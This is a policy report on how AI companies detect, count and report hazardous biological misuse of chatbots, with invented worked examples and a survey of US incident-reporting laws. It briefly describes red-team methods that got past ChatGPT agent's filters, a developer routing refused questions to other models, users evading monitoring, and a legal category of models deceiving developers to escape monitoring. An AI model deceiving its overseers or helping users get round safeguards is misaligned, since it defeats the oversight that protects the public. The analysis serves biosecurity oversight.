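Companies could report the share of hazardous requests they blocked, the share they answered, and the time from a user's first hazardous message to human review. A regulator could use these figures to decide whether a model needs stronger filters or should have fewer users.

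The share of hazardous requests blocked is hard to interpret because a company can calculate it only for requests it knows were hazardous. A filter that detects only crude requests might block all of them and miss everything else, and the company would report 100%. To estimate what the filter missed, reviewers would have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations or send test requests. Companies also let some requests through by design, as with the toxin research that Anthropic's filter allowed.

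Average time to detection covers only the cases that someone eventually detects. If a company improves its methods and discovers a user who has been active for a year, that case will raise its average and make its detection look worse. Officials should therefore look at the dates of individual cases as well as the average.

### Movement between providers

A company could count the credible cases in which it finds evidence that the user also used another provider, and record whether it warned that provider. If users often turned to more than one provider, that would strengthen the case for a shared alert system over putting all the effort into one company's filters.

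The record of users moving to other providers is probably the least complete of the indicators. A company learns that its users also use other providers only by accident or from a warning. Anthropic found one case by reading code that sent refused biology questions to a competitor. It also found a developer of electronic warfare software in China who ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. If such a user dropped Claude altogether, the company would see one fewer case and might conclude that its safeguards had worked. *Beyond the Binary* notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse of such models. A fall in recorded movement may therefore mean that people have moved to models where companies cannot observe them.

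### The fields that Kolt and colleagues propose

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers report a broader set of information. It divides this information into three categories and gives examples for biosecurity.

| Category | General fields | Examples for biosecurity | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Details of the most advanced systems; current and upcoming training; current and expected applications, including usage statistics | Biology data used in training; methods used to improve biological capabilities; results on scientific tasks; intended users | Government only |
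| Risks and harms | Risk assessments before and after release; harms, incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities | How the developer tested for biological risk; how much the model adds to existing methods; records of access to dual-use capabilities and of policy violations | Government, other developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Technical safeguards; security, staff and customer screening, audits and review, including failures of these measures | Measures to reduce harmful outputs; identity checks and access limits; procedures for investigating violations, reporting incidents and responding to malicious use | Government, other developers and independent experts |

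Most of these fields describe the model or the company. The records of access and policy violations come closest to measuring hazardous use, but Kolt and colleagues do not specify how to count either. Under their proposal, government, other developers and outside experts would all receive information on violations, but only government would receive usage statistics, so the other two groups could not calculate a violation rate.

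To protect commercial secrets, an incident report would describe the hazardous use but omit the model's design and training data. Developers would receive information only if they contributed their own. Reports to developers and outside experts could leave out the company's name, but the government would normally receive it. A specialised biosecurity agency might be a better recipient than a single body that collects everything.

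Kolt and colleagues recognise that companies may misreport, by mistake or deliberately. They suggest legal penalties, approved auditors, and protection from liability for companies that report in good faith. They leave open how often companies should report.

### Why the totals cannot be added up

A government can't add companies' flag counts together to get the number of instances of hazardous use, even if every company counts honestly. Each company chooses what its filter flags and how much evidence its investigators need before they call a case credible. If one company reports 20,000 flags and another reports 1,000, the government would be wrong to announce 21,000 instances of hazardous use.

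Filters behave differently across chatbots. In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) asked four chatbots 73 harmless science and technology questions. Google's and Meta's models scored very highly, ChatGPT's answers were thinner, and Claude gave the sparsest answers and apparently refused some questions by mistake.

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, show how this affects the totals. Each has 10 million conversations in a quarter, of which 50,000 concern biology and 1,000 are hazardous. Each person has only one conversation. Investigators at both companies are equally good, review every flag and use the same definition of a credible case. Only the filters differ. Alder's filter flags anything close to a dangerous subject, while Birch's looks for requests for practical help.

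| Invented figures | Alder | Birch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hazardous conversations flagged | 950 | 800 |
| Harmless biology conversations flagged | 19,600 | 490 |
| Total flags | 20,550 | 1,290 |
| Credible cases | 19 | 16 |
| Flags per credible case | 1,082 | 81 |

Alder and Birch have identical users, but Alder reports 16 times as many flags, which makes its users look far more dangerous. A flag at Birch is 13 times as likely to lead to a credible case, which might suggest instead that Birch has the worse problem.

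A government could correct for the difference if it knew how each filter performed. Let *F* be the number of flags, *B* the number of biology conversations and *H* the number of hazardous ones. If the filter flags a share *s* of hazardous conversations and a share *f* of harmless ones, then

*F* = *sH* + *f*(*B* − *H*), so *H* = (*F* − *fB*) / (*s* − *f*).

Alder's filter flags 95% of hazardous conversations and 40% of harmless ones, while Birch's flags 80% and 1%. With these figures, the formula gives 1,000 hazardous conversations at each company. But small errors in these rates can change the estimate greatly. If officials believed that Alder's filter flagged 41% of harmless conversations instead of 40%, they would estimate only 93 hazardous ones there. To measure the rates this precisely, officials could run both filters on the same large, confidential set of sample conversations, although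 real users' questions might still differ from the samples.

Shared definitions would help with the rest. A flag might mean one account that a biology filter marked at least once in the quarter. A credible case might require two trained reviewers to apply the same written criteria. Even then, a person who used both companies' models would appear twice in the total.

Companies and governments have started to standardise related kinds of reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three company reports with this standard and found noticeable differences. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires standard reporting templates for online platforms, which OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* describes as a way to make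 providers' figures consistent and comparable. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also uses them. A template alone would not solve the problem of Alder and Birch, since both could correctly enter their flags in the same field.

Agreeing on definitions may take time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that companies still word their biological risk thresholds differently, although the thresholds overlap more on known weapons than on novel ones. Commenters on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) objected that it did not precisely define "incident" or "harm". In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a ranking of AI security needs with input from more than 20 leaders and experts put sharing information and incidents second in importance. The resulting agenda also calls for harmonised terminology.

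### A fictional quarterly return

The following return is invented. A company called Larch sends it to a government biosecurity office after the second quarter.

| Larch (invented) | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total conversations | 2.0 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Conversations the filter could check | 1.6 billion | 1.75 billion |
| Biology flags | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Flags that a person reviewed | 8,000 | 8,000 |
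| Credible cases | 12 | 15 |
| Accounts banned for hazardous biology | 300 | 420 |
| People referred to the police | 2 | 2 |
| Credible cases involving an apparently trained biologist | 7 | 10 |
| Credible cases with a known institution | 4 | 6 |
| Credible cases involving a user who returned after a ban | 3 | 6 |
| Credible cases at the planning stage or earlier | 9 | 10 |
| Credible cases about obtaining materials | 1 | 1 |
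| Credible cases about laboratory work | 2 | 4 |
| Credible cases about release | 0 | 0 |
| Share of flagged requests blocked | 92% | 97% |
| Share of flagged requests answered | 8% | 3% |
| Median time to human review of credible cases | 9 days | 4 days |
| Credible cases with evidence of another provider | 1 | 5 |

Larch notes that it installed a new filter on the first day of the second quarter. When it ran the old and new filters on the same week of conversations, the new one produced 1.5 times as many flags. Larch also notes that it began to receive warnings from another AI company in the second quarter.

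An analyst would first calculate the flag rate for the conversations that the filter could check, which rose 60%, from 25 to 40 per million. The new filter alone would have raised the rate to about 37.5, leaving an increase of roughly 7% that it doesn't explain. This might mean that hazardous use rose slightly, that more of the customers were biologists, or that the week in which Larch compared the filters was unusual. The analyst could rule out a 60% surge in hazardous use, but could not establish that hazardous use had increased at all.

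The increase in credible cases from 12 to 15 is small enough to be chance. The count also depends on staffing. Larch's staff reviewed 8,000 flags in each quarter, so the share they reviewed fell from 20% to about 11%. The other 62,000 flags may include more credible cases. The analyst could reasonably ask Larch to hire more reviewers, or to show that it picks the most serious flags for review.

The clearest warning, in the first two rows, is the increase in conversations that the filter could not check. They rose from 400 million to 750 million, and from 20% to 30% of the total. The return contains no information on what happened in them. Officials would want to know which customers are responsible and whether Larch has verified who they are.

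The increase in cases involving another provider is probably partly due to the new warnings, since Larch had received none before. The faster reviews are encouraging, but only for the cases Larch found. The higher blocking rate may simply mean that the new filter flags more requests that are easy to recognise. The analyst also can't calculate how many people are planning attacks or how many attacks the safeguards prevented. The office would have to ask the police what they found about the four people referred to them.

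### Sources outside the companies

Officials can check some company figures independently, for example by having government testers use public chatbots as ordinary customers do. In *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress, reported that it obtained usable plans for attacks unrelated to biology from four leading chatbots in spring 2026. In a similar test for biosecurity, officials would know which requests were hazardous and when testers sent them, so they could measure the share blocked and the time to detection. But such a test may overstate what real users would obtain if the testers are unusually persistent.

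Makers of synthetic DNA could report how many orders they refuse and how many customers fail their checks. If an AI company has also identified one of those customers as a credible case, investigators have a much stronger reason to act than either record alone would give them. A refused order does not necessarily indicate misuse, because a legitimate laboratory may have incomplete paperwork. The number of refusals can also change when the screening rules change, just as a new filter at an AI company changes the number of flags.

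Police investigations can find evidence of intent or of materials in someone's home, which conversations with a language model usually lack. A government could review every criminal case that involves a biological agent or toxin and record whether the suspect used a language model, which one, and whether the company had flagged the account. This would reveal some of the cases that companies missed, including those of people who ran models on their own computers. However, there would be few cases, and the review would miss anyone the police never caught.

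The number of times police ask companies for data is a much weaker indicator. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for users' content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from 75 and 10 in the previous six months. These figures cover every kind of investigation and may have risen because police have learned that chatbot records can be useful evidence.

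Public incident databases are the cheapest source, and Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by monitoring such public channels. According to Kolt and colleagues, the AI Incident Database contained more than 2,000 reports of harm by 2024, but it covered only tangible harms, not near misses, which a biosecurity office would particularly need to track.

A count of entries can also mix different kinds of event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news stories about AI and uses AI to summarise and label them. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* concerns members of the public who asked ChatGPT about weapons and poisons. The monitor's AI labelled it an "AI Incident" on the grounds that the answers directly or indirectly caused harm, although the entry identifies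 no victim. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) has a nearly identical title but draws on experts whom AI companies had hired to test their models. An official who counted both entries would mix public use with safety testing. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views, and a government should investigate each entry before counting it.

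## How is hazardous use detected, and what escapes detection?

The flags in a company's quarterly return come from the first step of a process that can end with a ban or a call to the police. Software does the early steps, because no company could pay people to read every conversation, and specialists do the later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have described parts of this process since 2025, and OpenAI has published some error rates.

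### From a prompt to a referral

The fullest description of a detection system covers ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses websites and runs code for the user. OpenAI released it in July 2025 with two automated filters. The first is a fast classifier that checks only whether text concerns biology. If the text does, a slower reasoning model compares it with a written scheme of hazardous content and determines whether the user may see the answer. The filters run on all of the product's traffic, checking what the user types, what the model sends to outside tools and its final answers.

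Under OpenAI's scheme, the model can give textbook explanations but should refuse help that almost nobody needs for a legitimate purpose, such as advice on disguising an order for synthetic DNA. When detailed help could be used to develop either a vaccine or a weapon, the model should give the public only a general answer.

OpenAI measured each filter's recall, the share of relevant text it catches, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The biology classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7% on text resembling ordinary traffic. The reasoning model had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a much harder test, which included borderline questions and exchanges that had fooled an earlier version. OpenAI tuned the filters to miss little, accepting more false alarms.

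The reasoning model therefore missed about one hazardous exchange in six on the hard test. It would presumably miss fewer in ordinary traffic, where many requests are cruder, but OpenAI gave no figure for that. The model's test precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 64.7%. This figure does not carry over to daily use, because precision depends on how common hazardous text is, and a test set contains far more of it than real traffic does.

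Skilled attackers can get past such filters. Over four rounds of testing, Britain's AI Security Institute found seven general methods that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI fixed all seven before release. The institute had inside information that an ordinary attacker would lack, so the result is better evidence of the value of testing than of the danger from the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a standing offer of up to $45,000 to outsiders who discover a new general method. By then, Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known method since May 2025, though it took longer than it had hoped to fix the ones people reported privately.

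OpenAI kept the two-filter design for GPT-5.6, according to NeuralTrust, a security company. It also added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause an answer while another check runs. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, while the best models refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. Refusal rates don't measure how often accounts are flagged, because a company can answer a prompt and still mark the account for review.

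A company largely chooses how many harmless requests its classifier catches. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that diverted almost all biology questions to the less capable Opus 5, because the company thought a single miss could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules in August with advice from experts and retrained it. In tests, the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new classifier generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change let more hazardous requests through.

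Blocking an answer can lead to a review of the user's whole account. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a blocked answer triggers further automated checks, and a person reviews the case when needed. For ChatGPT agent, the reviewers include specialists in biological threats, and they also look for one person using several accounts.

OpenAI tested these later steps with two days of traffic from people it had recruited to attack the filters. Every active tester ended up in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned all of their accounts. The process evidently works from end to end on people trying to extract as much hazardous material as they can, but a cautious user would produce much less evidence of misuse.

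Anthropic can begin an investigation without any classifier. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources among the starting points. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They consider facts that a filter does not use, such as the military institute named in the grant application on the mosquito-borne virus. After a ban, they use what they learned to improve the classifiers and sometimes share it with governments.

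The last decision, whether to only ban the user or also tell the police, is a matter of judgement. OpenAI says it may notify the police in "egregious" or "extreme" cases, and gives no error rate for its human reviewers. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran, a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme, praised the company's approach but thought the most critical question might be how quickly and effectively it could detect and stop a malicious user. Teran does not answer that question, and OpenAI's documentation for ChatGPT Agent gives no detection times.

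### Why weeks of use reveal more than one prompt

OpenAI worked through the stages of a biological weapons project with outside experts and concluded that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over a similar period. A project this long leaves many traces, and questions that look ordinary one at a time may form a worrying sequence. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives an example from cybersecurity in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect.

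Counting flags across a user's message history can reveal hazardous use that a filter would usually miss in a single message. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter has a 10% chance of flagging each hazardous message, and an attacker sends 50 of them. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Now suppose that a virologist sends 1,000 harmless messages, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag. The virologist has a 63% chance of at least one flag, so a company that investigated everyone after one flag would investigate most such virologists. If it waited for three flags, it would investigate the attacker 89% of the time and the virologist 8% of the time.

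In practice, flags are not independent of one another. A virologist who studies a dangerous virus may set off the filter every day, while an attacker who has learned which wording passes may never do so. Reviewers therefore have to read the sequence of a user's prompts as well as count the flags. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) includes this kind of monitoring, which can identify a user even when no single prompt triggers a filter. The Forum warns that abusive patterns are hard to define without invading users' privacy or flagging harmless research.

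OpenAI has started to make its model's responses depend on a user's history. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. It tested the combined signals on conversations about self-harm and violence. They may be harder to use in biology, where many professionals ask alarming questions as part of their work.

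The assumption that an attacker would need help throughout a long project could be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, leaving reviewers very little history to examine. It considers sustained help far more useful to an attacker, but says it cannot be confident of this.

Anthropic also came to value stored conversations more as its models improved. In February 2026 it said that it had given less priority to searching past conversations for ways around its filters, because the results were not actionable enough. By August it required business customers using its most capable models to let it keep data for 30 days, which it called "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". The two positions are compatible because the February decision concerned a narrower purpose.

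### Why most flags are false

Even an excellent filter produces mostly false alarms when dangerous users are very rare. Suppose one billion people use a model over a year and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter catches 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second review then keeps 95% of the flagged dangerous users and 1% of the flagged harmless ones. The last row adds a human specialist who is as accurate as the second review.

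| Invented figures | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Harmless users per dangerous user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | about 10,000,000 |
| After the filter | 99 | about 1,000,000 | about 10,100 |
| After the second review | 94 | about 10,000 | about 106 |
| After the specialist | 89 | about 100 | about 1.1 |

Each check multiplies the odds that a flagged account belongs to a dangerous user by a fixed ratio. The filter is 990 times as likely to flag a dangerous user as a harmless one (0.99 ÷ 0.001), and the second review is 95 times as likely to keep a dangerous user flagged as a harmless one (0.95 ÷ 0.01). Together they multiply the odds by about 94,000. But the odds started at one in ten million, so fewer than 1% of the accounts still flagged after both checks belong to dangerous users.

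The calculation assumes that each check adds new evidence. If a virologist's messages look alarming and the second reviewer sees only those messages, the reviewer will tend to repeat the filter's mistake. A specialist who finds out where the virologist works and whether the questions match their published research is much more likely to correct it.

The assumed rate of false flags, 0.1% of users, may also be too low. When Fable 5 was new, its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. That figure is an upper limit and covers all subjects, not just biology. But most people have many sessions in a year, so even a much lower rate per session could flag more than 0.1% of users.

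The number of dangerous users affects the results as much as the quality of the filter does, but nobody knows that number. If there were 1,000 dangerous users instead of 100, about one in 12 accounts left after the second review would belong to one of them. If there were only ten, about one in 1,060 would.

A law that sent every flag straight to the state would therefore deliver about a million names, including those of 99 dangerous users. If a police officer spent one day on each name, this would occupy about 4,500 officers for a year. Sending only the accounts still flagged after the second review would reduce this to about 46 officers, and sending only those still flagged after the specialist's review would occupy one officer for less than a year. Waiting for the specialist would miss ten of the 99 dangerous users the filter had caught, but the police could investigate the other 89 properly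 and would not hold files on nearly a million harmless people.

One argument for sending names a little earlier is that the state may hold intelligence that a company lacks. A name that also appears in a terrorism investigation deserves more attention. Comparing the 10,000 accounts from the second review with such records might replace much of the specialist's work. This argument supports checking only a short list, because even a very accurate comparison of a million raw flags would produce many chance matches.

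### Counting users without identifying them

A government that only wants to follow trends does not need users' names. A company could run a classifier over its conversations and record a broad label for each user, such as "asked for help obtaining materials". It would then count the users with each label and give the government only the counts.

Even counts of users can expose individuals. If a table shows one user at a named institute, colleagues may guess who it is. If one table covers all users and another covers everyone outside that institute, anyone can subtract one from the other to get the institute's count. A company can reduce the risk by hiding any count below a minimum, such as 20 people, and by using broad categories of place and profession.

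The company can also add random noise to each count, using a method called differential privacy. If each person can change a count by at most one, the company chooses a number ε (epsilon) and adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which raises or lowers the count by an average of 1/ε. Including or leaving out any one person then changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. If ε is 0.5, the average size of the noise is 2 and the factor is about 1.65, so a reader learns little about whether a particular person is in the count.

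Noise of that size makes no practical difference to a count of 70,000 flags, but it could turn three cases involving release into one or five. A minimum count of 20 would hide them. The method is therefore weakest for the rare cases that matter most to a biosecurity office. Repeated publication also weakens the protection. Four quarterly counts with an ε of 0.5 each can add up to an ε of 2 for someone who appears in all of them, which raises the factor to about 7.4.

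Totals also reflect the filter's mistakes. If the number of dangerous users in the earlier example doubled from 100 to 200, the filter would produce 99 more flags on top of a million, an increase of 0.01%. A few more biology students asking questions before an exam could increase the total by the same amount. Officials can use totals to see whether more people are asking about biology and how a filter's behaviour has changed, but they cannot use them to detect a small group planning an attack.

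### Customers whose conversations the company cannot read

Under zero data retention, a company can still filter each exchange as it happens, as OpenAI does, but it keeps no record of past exchanges. To preserve that record, Anthropic required 30 days of storage for its most capable models, although it expected the rule to be unpopular and to threaten its business if competitors did not follow.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduces Private Safety Processing, a system intended to review a customer's conversation history without OpenAI reading it. The conversations stay on storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across related conversations and sends OpenAI an alert that gives only the type of risk and its severity. OpenAI's staff cannot read the conversations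 even after an alert, but they can act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and may choose to share the content.

This arrangement could work well for a drug company worried about one of its employees, but it works badly when the customer is the threat, because only the customer can let a specialist see the evidence. An innocent laboratory that did not want to reveal confidential research would also struggle to prove an alert wrong. If a government asked OpenAI about a serious alert, OpenAI could initially pass on little more than a category, a severity and the customer's name. OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers in August 2026. It now sets out terms for using the system in its developer documentation, where it also reserves the right to exclude particular models from zero data retention.

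Resellers cause a different problem, because one account may carry questions from several people and one person's questions may be spread across many accounts. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had secretly passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The requests came from customers who thought they were using Kimi. If one of them had asked 50 related questions about a pathogen, each might have reached Anthropic through a different account, and reviewing accounts one at a time would not have connected them.

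Some users of monitored companies' models are exempt from the filters. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the blocking classifier. Users on classified American government networks did not need the classifier, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. Anthropic vets these organisations and monitors how its trusted customers use the model, but someone who stole an exempt user's login might get the same exemption.

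According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its biological weapons filters were off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months. A government that relied on counts of blocked requests would have learned nothing about those chats, though contractors are not the general public and the disclosure is not evidence that any of them sought a weapon.

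### Models and tools outside the companies' view

Open-weight models leave the largest gap in detection, and they are not far behind the models that companies monitor. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that they trailed the best closed models by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and Epoch AI expected them to catch up rapidly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis benchmark scores that the best downloadable model was about three months behind by December 2026. Neither estimate measures biology specifically, but a company that starts to guard a new capability may have less than a year before people can download a model with a similar one.

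Anyone who has the files can also retrain the model. *Beyond the Binary* warns that retraining can remove a model's refusals at little cost, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licences that forbid misuse are hard to enforce.

Capabilities can also pass from a monitored model to an unmonitored one. Anthropic found Chinese developers training their models on Claude's answers, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. In Anthropic's research, this kind of training could help a model gain dangerous biological capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little biology, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over.

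Developers that keep their models on their own servers can see how people use them, but not all of them monitor that use closely. *Beyond the Binary* found in 2025 that safety practices differed greatly between companies. Mistral, a French developer, had published a scheme for filtering what users type but no further tests of dangerous capabilities. The safety frameworks of Frontier Model Forum members all mentioned automated monitoring of prompts and answers, but only some mentioned monitoring users' behaviour over time. These frameworks describe plans, so a company may do more or less than its framework contains.

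Biological design tools are harder to monitor than chatbots. A chatbot's filter can check for worrying requests in ordinary language, but many design tools take in and produce genetic sequences or protein structures, with no explanation of the user's purpose. The Frontier Model Forum reported in July 2025 that automated detection of hazardous use was common for language models but existed only in theory for biological tools.

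Many of these tools are also free to download. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. The analysts examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, and the tools with more potential for misuse were no harder to obtain than the others. A government could ask the operators of online tools to keep records, but those records would not cover tools run on a laboratory's own computers.

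A state weapons programme could avoid commercial monitoring by running its own model, or a downloaded one, on a closed network. American intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The group in Yemen that used Claude for guided rockets had already built simulation software that worked offline by the time Anthropic banned the group. Commercial monitoring might catch state scientists who choose an American model, as in Anthropic's five cases, but other governments would need spies, defectors or inspections to learn about those who don't.

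### Does stricter monitoring drive dangerous users elsewhere?

The developer of the covert platform for virologists responded to Claude's refusals by sending biology questions to more permissive models. Before releasing this change, the developer tested it with questions that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. This is direct evidence that a company's safeguards changed where hazardous questions went, although nobody has shown that the people who asked them intended harm.

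The bird flu researcher, by contrast, stayed with Anthropic and settled for its weakest models. Anthropic considers this a partial success because those models gave much less help and it could still read the messages. Moving a user to another model is therefore useful if that model is much worse, but less so if the user can switch to an unmonitored model that is only a few months behind.

Stricter monitoring could reduce the number of dangerous users a company finds. Suppose a company detects 80% of its dangerous users and could raise this to 95% by storing more data and reviewing more accounts. If more than about 16% of the dangerous users left in response, the company would find fewer than before (0.95 × 0.84 ≈ 0.80). Those who left might get less useful help elsewhere, which would be a benefit, but neither the company nor the government would know what they were doing.

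The size of the effect is still unknown because the evidence comes from people whom Anthropic caught, and it would not include someone who switched to a private model. Comparable records from several companies would help. For example, when Fable 5 began to answer more biology questions in August 2026, officials could have used them to check whether such questions became less common elsewhere. But most of the people who switched to Fable 5 would have been students and patients, and dangerous users may behave differently.

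A user's skill probably makes a large difference to whether they escape detection. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it monitored for biological misuse and might notify the police. That summer it found hundreds of people asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. Some may never have heard of the policy, and others may have had nothing to hide, but they did not seek out an unmonitored model. The developer who served the virologists, by contrast, was back on Claude within days of a ban.

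## What may and must companies tell governments, and who receives it?

When investigators at an AI company judge a case credible, the company has to decide whether to tell anyone outside. A law can require it to report harm that has already happened, a dangerous capability found in its model, or a user's attempt to misuse the model. If a government receives only reports of harm, it learns about an attack after people are ill. Capability reports can come earlier, but they describe what the model could do for anyone and don't identify users. Officials need reports of attempted misuse to learn about a particular person in time to stop them, but few laws require these reports.

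In a hypothetical case, a man with an ordinary chatbot account spends three weeks asking how to obtain a dangerous pathogen without alarming a supplier. The filter blocks every request. The company's investigators discover that he has rented laboratory space, judge the case credible and close his account. He has hurt nobody and has learned nothing useful from the model, but he can open an account with another company the same afternoon.

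### State laws in the United States

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Three of the four kinds of incident involve harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or injury after loss of control of the model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, even if no one is harmed, provided that this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

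The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A model could contribute by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, for example, but giving information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model does not count.

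Under SB 53, the company would not have to report the man with the rented laboratory. This would be true even if the filter had failed and the model had answered every question, as long as he had not yet used the answers. A faster emergency rule requires developers to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, but only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and an attack that someone is still preparing is not yet such an incident.

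Even a completed attack might fall outside the law if it were small, because the wording is ambiguous. If a poisoner used a model's advice to kill a dozen people, the developer could argue that the risk that came true was not catastrophic, since there were far fewer than 50 victims. A prosecutor could reply that the risk was catastrophic and the poisoner merely did less harm than the model made possible.

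New York's RAISE Act (as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 (enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) define a critical safety incident in almost the same words as California's law. Neither would require a report on the man. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the Illinois duties begin only in 2028, but the section on incidents sets no later date.

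The laws differ mainly in how quickly companies must report and who receives the reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, calls New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days. The difference may matter little for a biological attack, because hospitals would probably notice dozens of casualties before the developer connected them with its model. A short deadline is more useful when a model deceives its developer, because nobody outside the company would otherwise know.

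All three states also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but they reserve the main fines for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Carahsoft's summary of the enacted law, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also gives a maximum of $3 million.

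The state laws could still cover attempted misuse indirectly. Each requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them if they don't follow it. If a company promised in its framework to refer credible cases to the police, the state could enforce that promise. This gives companies a reason to promise less. New York's new AI office may also consider more reporting requirements. The law's examples are information gathered after an incident and plans for sharing information, so a rule requiring companies to report suspicious users might go further than the legislature intended.

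### Bills in Congress

No equivalent federal law exists. The Congressional Research Service found in mid-November 2026 that Congress had enacted no legislation giving agencies broad authority to regulate AI. Several bills would create reporting channels. The most relevant to biology is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, his office presents the bill as a remedy for the government's lack of any formal way to learn when something goes wrong.

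The bill would have the Commerce Department decide which models and developers it covers. Covered developers would have to report capabilities that could materially help people develop, acquire or use biological weapons, if the model gave significant uplift to people who would otherwise lack the ability. Claude Mythos Preview might have qualified, since Anthropic thought it had probably crossed the company's lower threshold for such weapons.

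The bill would also require developers to report a near miss if serious harm was reasonably likely and was avoided only because of circumstances unrelated to the developer's safeguards. The bill's examples of such circumstances are a third party's conduct, a user's lack of ability or intent, and other luck.

The company that blocked the man with the laboratory would have nothing to report under this clause, because its own filter stopped him. If the filter had failed and a DNA supplier had then refused his order, the company might have had to report it. If the filter had failed and he had given up because he lacked the skill, it is less clear whether the company would have had to report it. The company could argue that an unskilled man was never reasonably likely to cause harm, yet the bill lists lack of ability among the lucky circumstances that make a near miss reportable. Commerce would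 have to settle this in its guidance. Some of the poison and weapon requests that ChatGPT answered in 2025 would raise the same question.

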